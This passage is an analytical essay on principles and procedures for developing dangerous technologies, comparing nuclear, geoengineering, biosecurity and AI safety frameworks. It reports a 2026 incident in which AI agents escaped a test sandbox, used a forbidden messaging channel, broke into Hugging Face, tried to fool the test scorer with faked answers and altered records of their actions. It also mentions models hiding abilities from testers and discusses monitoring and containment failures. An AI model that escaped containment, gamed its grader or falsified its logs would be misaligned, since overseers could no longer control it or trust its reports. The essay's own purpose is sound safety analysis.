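The first principle would have ruled out the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the government hid from most of Congress. Saunders accepts secrecy only when current intelligence shows a specific threat. Even then, developers could ask outsiders in advance about hypothetical cases. At least one person without a conflict of interest must take part in the decision. He thinks this excludes people who have spent years making the system safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it might fail.

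Under the second principle, a developer must write a case that covers the costs to the rest of society and examines risks as rigorously as benefits, then submit it to independent reviewers. Saunders suggested that benefits might have to be ten times the costs, to allow for mistakes in the calculation. He ranks a mathematical proof of safety as the best evidence a developer could offer, but nobody can specify the risks of AI mathematically. Next comes a solid theory of the kind nuclear physicists had, then a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) that scientists broadly accept, and finally "vibes".

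The ranking matters most for a system that has already shown it can be dangerous. Saunders counts it as moderately good evidence if the developers understand why and can prevent every similar failure. If they have only patched the behaviour they found, they don't know how many similar problems remain, which he considers unacceptable when a catastrophe is possible.

Saunders gives few numbers. He writes that a 1 in 1,000 chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere would probably have been too high, but he does not say what chance would have been low enough. Arthur Compton's reported limit was over 300 times stricter than 1 in 1,000. Saunders also wrote that calculations had ruled out ignition beyond reasonable doubt before the test. A reader corrected him, pointing out that Enrico Fermi and others were still rechecking the calculations on the day of the test.

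The next four principles concern races. Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world and justifying it by saying that the world is better off if the developer wins. That justification may or may not ever be good, but his principles would at least forbid a developer to assume that it is. The developer has to write down in advance when it would stop racing, for example once its lead is large enough. It could then stay in business and work on making its existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones.

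The developer must also check that its rival could really win the race. Saunders warns that a close rival may be keeping up only by copying the leader, in which case it may never overtake. Before racing, the developer should at least try to negotiate. He also suggests recruiting the rival's scientists or competing on safety. His most drastic alternative is sabotage, like the wartime attacks on heavy-water production in Norway. He does not advocate it today, and he would leave it to governments, to be used only against a reckless opponent.

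The seventh principle comes from the experience of Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and later had no say over its use. Szilard petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. The eighth principle is that employees should watch for signs that they have lost their influence, such as superiors who withhold important information or leave bad decisions uncorrected. Saunders thinks the safest default is then to leave.

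Saunders applied this to himself when he and several colleagues objected to an early draft of OpenAI's rules for dangerous models. The draft left open whether the company would release a system it had placed in its highest risk category. OpenAI then promised not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, and Saunders gives it some credit for that. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and the rules did not make clear whether anyone outside the company would have a say.

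### How large a margin, and who should judge?

Some readers objected to the tenfold margin. One argued that it would cripple honest developers, because they would hardly ever find that an AI project with large risks passed the test, but conceded that the rule might still be a good one. Another wanted to replace the number with questions about how many people without a stake in the decision had examined it carefully, how varied they were, and whether they agreed.

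Saunders conceded that he had confused different kinds of decisions, and he withdrew the tenfold margin for risks of extinction. He now leaned towards requiring about a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for the developer's bias. This has to mean 95% confidence that the gamble is worth taking, because requiring only a 95% chance that it turns out well would permit a 5% chance of killing everyone.

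The new standard may not be much looser than the old one. Suppose a developer estimates the ratio of benefits to costs, and the errors, measured as multiples, follow a bell curve. If the estimate is within a factor of four of the truth about two-thirds of the time, a tenfold margin gives about a 95% chance that the benefits are larger than the costs. If the estimate is within a factor of two that often, a margin of about three is enough, but if it is only within a factor of ten, the developer needs a margin of about 44. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed by a factor of eight on the chance that AI would cause extinction, and a tenfold margin does not look especially strict when estimates are that rough.

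The first principle also drew the objection that a very broad audience can be a poor judge. A developer that answers to everyone may follow only the few values that everyone shares. It may also learn to say as little as possible, since somebody will misread whatever it says. The objection favored having developers answer to a small group that they trust to look closely, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, while the public watches. Another reader thought informing the public was more important than asking for its authority. Saunders admitted that the principle was vague and perhaps too idealistic, but he still wanted developers to try to answer to a wider group of people.

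I think both sides are partly right, because they have different jobs in mind. A small group of experts is better at checking a developer's evidence, while the wider public has the better claim to set the limit on risk. Who picks the experts also matters, as the complaints about Brookhaven's panel showed.

Saunders also softened his advice to resign. He said the decision depends on whether people have better alternatives and how much power they really have, and that he would not blame someone who stayed but kept a clear sense of what was wrong.

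### Outside approval in nuclear power and geoengineering

Saunders leaves developers to find their own judges, but nuclear operators already have a regulator to judge them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), co-sponsored by eight other international bodies, sets out ten principles for the peaceful use of radiation. Under these principles, the operator has the main responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. Governments must set up a regulator that is independent of the operator, even if the operator is part of the government. Nobody may start up a plant until the regulator is satisfied that the safety measures are adequate. A plant that runs for a long time may continue only if later reassessments satisfy the regulator.

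The IAEA requires a plant's benefits to outweigh its risks, as Saunders's second principle does, but does not specify by how much. Operators must also make the plant as safe as they reasonably can, and no individual may bear an unacceptable risk. That last rule would forbid a reactor that brought cheap power to millions but put one village in serious danger. Saunders has no such rule, so a large enough benefit to the majority could outweigh almost any danger to a few people.

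The remaining principles require managers to put safety first, protect future generations, prepare for emergencies and deal with radiation left over from the past. Operators must also use several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure can cause harm.

These principles leave large gaps. They do not cover nuclear weapons, and states can choose whether to adopt them, except for operations that the agency assists. Regulation is also national. Under the principles, a government should protect people beyond its borders, but a neighbouring country gets no veto over a reactor whose fallout could reach it.

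Geoengineering has no established regulator. In 2009 five academics sent a short list of rules to a committee of Britain's House of Commons that was studying how to govern it. Their *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* (Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues, 2009) became known as the Oxford Principles. The committee endorsed them the next year but said some needed further development, and the British government then endorsed the committee's report.

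The Oxford Principles call for regulation of geoengineering as a public good, public participation in decisions, disclosure of research plans and results, independent assessment of impacts, and governance before deployment. Private companies may take part, but public authorities must regulate them in the public interest. Researchers should consult the people their work would affect and, ideally, get their consent. Putting particles in the stratosphere would probably require a global agreement, so the principles would forbid one country or a rich individual from cooling the planet alone.

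An editorial in *Nature* criticized the principles for not specifying what researchers should do. In *The Oxford Principles*, Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013) replied that useful legal principles are often abstract. For example, nobody can list every way a doctor might be negligent, but patients would worry without a rule against negligence. They proposed that before each stage of research, from computer models to field trials, researchers explain to reviewers how they will meet each principle. The reviewers could withhold approval.

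Rayner and colleagues leave open whether the people affected by an experiment should be able to veto it, because countries have different ideas of consent. They also concede that an experiment large enough to show whether a method works might amount to deployment. In that case, "governance before deployment" would require governance to be in place before that experiment.

Later principles correct the earlier ones in at least one respect. The 2009 memorandum stated that there was no evidence that geoengineering research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2024 the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, published five principles under which researchers should guard against that effect, according to Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024).

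### Codes that leave developers to judge themselves

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists, have unusually wide political support. They grew out of a proposal that China and Pakistan made in 2016 to members of the treaty banning biological weapons. Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote the final text with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 scientific academies. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) reports that both the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department supported the work.

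*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), which China and Pakistan submitted to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, sets out ten voluntary guidelines. They cover ethics, law, research conduct, the welfare of research subjects, risk management, training, publication, public engagement, the duties of institutions and international cooperation. They apply to funders and managers as well as laboratory scientists. They focus on deliberate misuse, though the text describes unintentional harm as equally important.

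The guidelines would clearly forbid a scientist to help make a biological weapon, but it is harder to say what else they would forbid. The Australian researchers who accidentally made a deadlier mousepox virus could have followed all ten and still done the experiment. They would have had to consider how others might misuse their work and weigh the benefits of publishing against the danger, but the guidelines do not specify what conclusion should have stopped them.

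The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are vaguer still. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the conference behind the 23 principles in January 2017, at the same California site where biologists had met in 1975. Under the principles, designers of advanced AI are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, and have a responsibility to shape those implications. Teams developing AI should cooperate actively so that racing doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety. AI that improves itself must be subject to "strict safety and control measures", and superintelligence must be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, rather than for a single state or company.

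The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). This probably helps to explain why the principles are vague, since a rule that would have stopped somebody's project would have been unlikely to get that much support from AI developers.

Even sympathetic researchers asked for more precision. One principle is that efforts to reduce catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin said this could mean the probability of a disaster, the damage, or the product of the two, and that the choice could change the conclusion. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that effort should go where it would do the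 most good, which might be a smaller risk that people can reduce. He offered a version with "more teeth", in which building human-level AI calls for extraordinary care and enough trust between researchers that nobody feels pressed to rush. His version is clearer about the danger but contains no instruction to stop.

The companies that promised at the Seoul summit to define intolerable risks also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a system at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

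However, each company judges for itself whether a system stays below the threshold. Governments may help define the threshold "as appropriate". Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by explaining that they don't. A company may also change its approach, as long as it publishes its reasons.

Suppose tests show that a new AI model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, and the company trains it to refuse the requests that the testers tried. Saunders would forbid the release, because the company has only patched the failures it found. Under rules like the IAEA's, the company would have to convince an independent regulator first. Under the Seoul commitments, it may release the model if it believes that the remaining risk is below its own threshold. The company and its critics could both cite the Asilomar principles,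 because they could disagree about what is commensurate.

### Where the principles agree, and what they leave out

| Principles | Independent review | Disclosure | Control before deployment | When to stop | Who may overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Yes | To lawmakers, and ideally the public | The broadest authority possible | On conditions the developer writes in advance | No particular body |
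| IAEA | Yes, by a regulator | The regulator informs and consults the public | The regulator must be satisfied first | If a reassessment does not satisfy the regulator | The regulator |
| Oxford | Yes | All plans and results | Governance must exist first | Not stated in the original; later, if reviewers withhold approval | Reviewers, under the 2013 proposal |
| Tianjin | Institutions set up their own oversight | Weighed against the danger of misuse | Existing laws only | Not stated | Not stated |
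| Asilomar AI | Not required | The cause of any harm should be traceable | Strict controls on self-improving AI, but nobody named to apply them | Not stated | Not stated |
| Seoul | Optional | Public, with exceptions | The company's own rules | If the company cannot keep risks below its threshold | Not stated |

Most of the sets include some outside review, some disclosure and some control before deployment, but they differ on what these involve, most seriously on disclosure. Rayner and colleagues want researchers to publish everything, including failed experiments, with no exception for national security. They say anyone who wants to restrict publication should have to justify it. Under the Tianjin guidelines, scientists should limit the dangers of what they publish. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold information that would increase risk. They may also withhold commercially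 sensitive information if releasing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society.

This disagreement is partly due to differences between the technologies. Reading a paper on cooling the planet doesn't give someone the means to do it, but a paper on a deadlier virus might help someone make one, so it makes sense to publish less in biology. Commercial secrecy is much harder to defend because it protects the developer rather than the public, though a company could still show its evidence to a regulator in confidence.

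The last two columns, which are connected, have the most gaps. If nobody can overrule the developer, a stopping rule works only as long as the developer chooses to obey it. Only the nuclear principles clearly give both a condition for stopping and an existing type of body to enforce it. Nuclear regulators have an easier job than an AI regulator would, because scientists understand fairly well how radiation harms people and can set limits on the dose.

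In a September 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement. Its conditions are much clearer than anything in the 2017 principles, but it does not specify who would decide that scientists agreed.

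### Do principles keep regulators away?

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the Asilomar AI Principles strengthen the industry's control over the rules for AI. It traces the method to the biologists' meeting of 1975, which about 140 people attended, nearly all of them scientists. The organisers recommended safeguards that would let gene-splicing research resume, and the scientists saw avoiding strict regulation as one of the meeting's successes. The public had no part in choosing the questions for the 2017 AI principles, though it could read the principles themselves.

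The 1975 model also depended on who attended. Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, later advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to work with the public on regulation as early as possible. He wrote that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". By that standard, it was probably already too late for AI in 2017.

*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* makes the related complaint that vague principles leave the public trusting "technology elites" to interpret them reasonably.

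Saunders discusses SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that would have created a new state regulator to advise on frontier models. Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove the regulator from the bill, arguing that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm startups and innovation. Saunders thinks this went against his first principle, since the company could have suggested a better design. He gives Anthropic some credit for later accepting that the amended bill was workable.

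Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that a journalist asked the British government whether the voluntary commitments made in Seoul were enough. The government replied that they were "a historic first", which did not answer the question.

A better defence of principles is that nobody knows early on what a technology will become, so detailed laws may target the wrong thing. By the time its dangers are clear, the technology may be too widespread to change. Principles can guide developers in the meantime and later become binding, as the 1975 recommendations did when they became conditions for American government funding the following year. Rayner and colleagues say that a law on computer simulations of geoengineering would be excessive, but that voluntary rules would be inadequate for large field tests. Blue and Hogan object to letting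 the people who profit from a technology write the principles, but not to principles as such.

This reply works well for the Oxford Principles, which called for regulation from the start, and the nuclear principles hardly need it, because they require a regulator. It is weaker for the Asilomar and Seoul texts, because neither says when law should replace voluntary rules. It also gets weaker as a technology spreads. A geoengineer still running computer models can reasonably say that it is too early for detailed regulation, but a company that already sells its AI to the public cannot.

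## What does careful development look like in practice?

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have turned many of these principles into routine procedures, often after people died. Suppose a company wants to build an AI system that designs biology experiments and runs them on laboratory robots to find new antibiotics. It might also cause a laboratory accident, pursue a goal its makers never intended, or help someone make a pathogen. For each step of the project, the company can borrow a procedure from these industries and learn how that procedure has failed elsewhere.

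### Hazards and limits

The company starts by listing what could go wrong. Chemical engineers do this with a hazard and operability study, which the British firm ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if the pipe carried too much, too little or the wrong thing, or if the flow reversed. The AI company could ask the same about every order its system sends to the robots. This works well for familiar parts that behave in unexpected ways, but it can't find a hazard that nobody on the team can imagine. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety rules of 12 AI companies, and most came close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people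 might misuse their systems.

The company then decides how much risk it will accept, before it has any results to defend. Since nobody can directly measure the chance that an AI system will cause a pandemic, Stelling and colleagues want companies to tie the limit to measurements of how dangerous the system's abilities are and how well its safeguards work. The company might decide, for example, that if the system helps novices pass more than a fifth of a test of virus-making skills, its safeguards must stop 999 out of 1,000 attempts by expert testers to get that help. It should also explain why this would keep the risk below its limit, and pause if the safeguards fall short. But all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often rest on words too vague to measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable".

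### Defences before dangers

Before connecting its AI system to any robots, the company builds several independent layers of protection, an approach nuclear engineers call defence in depth. It might train the system to refuse dangerous requests, have separate software check every order for materials, and ask a biologist to approve unusual experiments. If each layer misses one dangerous request in 100, and the misses are unrelated, all three together miss one in a million. But if one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past every layer for the same reason, such as a manager's stolen password, the three together miss about one in 1,000. A fourth layer that accepts the same password would not help. The Fukushima nuclear plant suffered a shared failure of this kind in 2011, when an earthquake cut off its outside power and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators.

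A society can also build its defences first. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, many companies that make DNA to order check each order against the genes of dangerous pathogens and refuse suspicious ones. If cheap desktop DNA printers spread before they have reliable built-in screening, their owners could print the sequences these companies refuse to make.

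Suppose that printers able to make the DNA of a pandemic virus are five years away, reliable built-in screening is eight years away, and each year between carries a 1% chance of a man-made pandemic. The total risk over those three years is about 3%. Finishing the screening two years sooner or delaying the printers by two years would cut it to 1%. Speeding up the screening is usually easier, because a few researchers can do it without persuading every manufacturer in the world to wait, though the manufacturers would still have to install it.

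AI companies now make a similar case for cybersecurity. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and wants them to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widespread. Cybersecurity is harder than DNA screening because the protective and dangerous technologies are largely the same. An AI system that finds a flaw for someone to repair could also find it for a thief. The policy's success therefore depends on who gets the system first and how quickly defenders make repairs, and the policy gives developers a reason to build the dangerous ability.

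### Testing and containment

Developers can test in stages, as medicine does with new drugs. A drug goes to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands. The AI company could first have its system plan experiments on paper, then let it run harmless ones with a person approving each step, and only later let it work alone in a single laboratory.

Even a long run of successes supports only a modest claim. If *n* independent trials all go well, the highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, satisfies

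(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 experiments without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing that it was below 1 in a million would take about 3 million experiments without an accident.

Stages of testing also have to be far enough apart for any harm from one to show before the next begins. In 2006 doctors at a London hospital injected six volunteers with an experimental antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, but all six men suffered organ failure and were lucky to survive. If the doctors had waited a day after the first injection, the other five men would have escaped harm. Testing an AI system is further complicated because, as Stelling and colleagues note, a capable system might hide dangerous abilities from its testers.

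During the tests, the company has to keep the system contained. Biologists handle the most dangerous pathogens behind airlocks and filters, and treat the waste before it leaves. Containment often fails at a part of the building that nobody thought of as a barrier. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaky drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The software equivalent of a sealed laboratory is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment with no route to the internet. Its containment could fail in a similar way, through any ordinary service that it shares with the rest of the company.

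### *Challenger* and independent review

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 12°C, the coldest any joint had been on an earlier flight. NASA officials objected. A Thiokol executive then told the company's head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Thiokol, which depended on NASA for the contract, withdrew its advice.

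The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. In an appendix to its 1986 report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'.

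Managers also gradually relaxed their safety limits. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, but hot gas had burned some of them on earlier flights that landed safely. When the gas burned through a third of a ring's radius, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the damage was a sign that something was wrong, so nobody could infer safety from it.

Feynman suspected that managers either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep money coming from Congress, or believed their figure because they had lost touch with their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly risked lives, but had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal. Whichever explanation is right, the risk estimate should come from people whose budget, schedule and career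 do not depend on it, because insiders may deliberately understate the risk or may have got used to it.

The AI company should therefore pay outsiders to check its work, as companies do with their accounts. But paying for the review creates a conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from advising the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts hiding the losses that bankrupted Enron the next year. Reviewers need to be free to choose what they examine and to publish what they find, and they should have no other business with the developer.

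### The safety case and the decision

The company now writes a safety case, using its evidence to argue that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this system will not help a novice make a pathogen", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

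Stelling and colleagues describe the main kinds of argument an AI developer can make that a system is safe. The system may be unable to do the dangerous thing, safeguards may prevent it, or the system may be unlikely to try. Inability is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as systems improve. A company with a very capable system has to rely on safeguards or the system's good behaviour, and evidence for good behaviour is weak if the system can tell when someone is testing it.

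A safety case is of little use if the people writing it treat it as paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in a 2009 review that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway".

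Someone must then decide whether to go ahead. Before a rocket launch, a flight director asks each team whether it is "go", and a single "no-go" can stop the countdown. This works only if the default is to wait. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, said that the night before *Challenger* flew, NASA effectively asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, although normally they had to show that it was safe. The senior officials who gave the final approval didn't know that Thiokol had advised against launching. The AI company should name the person who decides and make sure that this person hears from anyone who disagrees.

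### Monitoring and reporting

After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, drug regulators learned to keep monitoring drugs they had approved. In 1964, Britain set up a national scheme for doctors to report suspected side effects. The AI company would likewise need to monitor both what its customers ask for and what the system does.

Monitoring is difficult when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a system takes 100 million actions a day, and one in a million is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones would raise 99 real alarms a day and about 100,000 false ones. Staff who check these alarms will soon expect each to be false, so the company also needs a rule for what they do when they are unsure.

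Finally, the company reports what went wrong, including near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and escaped, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 American aviation officials started a confidential reporting system that shields people from most penalties if they report an honest mistake. NASA runs it, rather than the agency that punishes pilots. Without such protection, people tend to keep quiet. Companies have a similar reason to keep quiet if reporting an incident brings lawsuits and hiding it carries no penalty.

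### Inside a frontier safety framework

AI companies set out their own versions of these procedures in frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing models and for responding when they become dangerous. According to Stelling and colleagues, a framework should explain how a company finds risks, measures them against a limit, and reduces them, and who is responsible for decisions and checks.

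OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model helps novices little more than a search engine would, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use connected equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. The imaginary antibiotics system would be in Tier 3 if it could use its robots to make a biological threat in this way.

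Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests to see whether it may have reached a new tier, then looks at further evidence, such as tests by outside experts. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the leaders. If the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards.

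Parts of OpenAI's framework are well designed. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. It regards a single round of tests as showing the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Tier 2 compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that keeps the accepted danger from rising with each new model. OpenAI also records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The framework specifies how bad a harm must be to count, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident, but gives no figure for how likely that harm is allowed to be.

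OpenAI still uses its older *Preparedness Framework*, which has similar levels called High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards even while developing the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But less capable OpenAI models had already broken out of a test.

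### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the sandbox where OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see what they could do, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request, and Forlini (2026) describes their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept faked answers. They also altered records of their own actions. The agents competently pursued the wrong goal, though a much less ambitious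 one than those in Bostrom's thought experiments.

The dates below come from Forlini's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message channel and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
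| 8 July | The main attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool raises another alarm |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI took 23 days from the June alarm to understand what its agents were doing, and the victim noticed the attack first. Better sensors alone would not have prevented this, since a sensor had worked in June and people had decided to carry on. As with the O-rings, a barrier had visibly failed without doing obvious harm, and the work continued. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

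Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start of the test. He told Ramesh (*When the sandbox won't hold*, 2026) that a long task can create new risks as an agent gains new abilities, so each change should prompt a new decision about whether to continue. David Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Governance Intelligence, concluded that developers should demand much more of containment than of a model's obedience.

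The layers of protection were not independent, either. Axios reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read credentials, including some for a security monitoring tool. Training may have made such break-ins more likely, because in some earlier runs models had received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules. Neither of the models involved was rated Critical, so the Preparedness Framework did not require the special safeguards that apply during development. Like most such frameworks, it focused mainly on the release of models, but these agents did their damage before any release. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models also hacked real systems during tests.

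The outside investigation was useful but limited. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the June decision to let the test continue, which an independent reviewer would most want to examine.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described its new approach on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company now divides a model's life into three stages, namely research, use by staff and use by outsiders. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

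During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm by itself. It trains its strongest models with no internet connection, and has teams of its own models continually try to break out of containment. Containment largely ends once employees start using a model for everyday work, since the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI says this changes the danger in a major way, and it tests the model's behaviour beforehand. Outsiders must also test the strongest models before public release.

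The company has also built a central halt system for research, which it describes in *Control Room*. Staff can use it to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. If the system itself fails, the models stop too. Railway air brakes work on the same principle. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a broken hose stops the train.

However, the 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to stop the model. On 20 September, a research agent gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. That is a big improvement on July, but people caused nearly all of the remaining delay. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had already set a rule that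 staff should pause an activity if it triggers one of the most serious alarms and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the right default, and it would have stopped the test in June if it had existed then and staff had followed it.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it proposed that developers should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The documents may still help expose gaps in knowledge, provided managers do not treat a completed one as proof of safety.

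In November OpenAI also began a trial in which four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Working inside the company should give reviewers a better view than they had in July. But OpenAI's leaders still decide what to do with the findings, whereas a nuclear regulator can keep a plant shut.

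Careful development costs money, which gives less careful competitors an advantage. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing costs of the work it covers. That month it also paused some training while it improved its safeguards. In TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed the pause but argued that a company should wait until it meets a safety standard, not for a fixed time. Drug testing works this way, since a drug moves to the next trial when its results are good enough.

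### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from older dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best commitments combined |
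|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring them against a limit | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and checking | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap is in deciding and checking, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. They could appoint an executive responsible for risk or have internal auditors check whether staff follow the rules, but seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Measuring risk against a limit has the lowest ceiling, which is consistent with how hard it is to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

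These scores measure what companies promise on paper. A company could score well by writing down promises it did not keep, while a careful company with a short document would score badly. Scoring also requires judgment, though Stelling and colleagues published the reasons and quotations behind all 780 scores so that others can check them. The standard comes from a proposal by some of the same researchers, and a company that managed risk well in another way might get little credit. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

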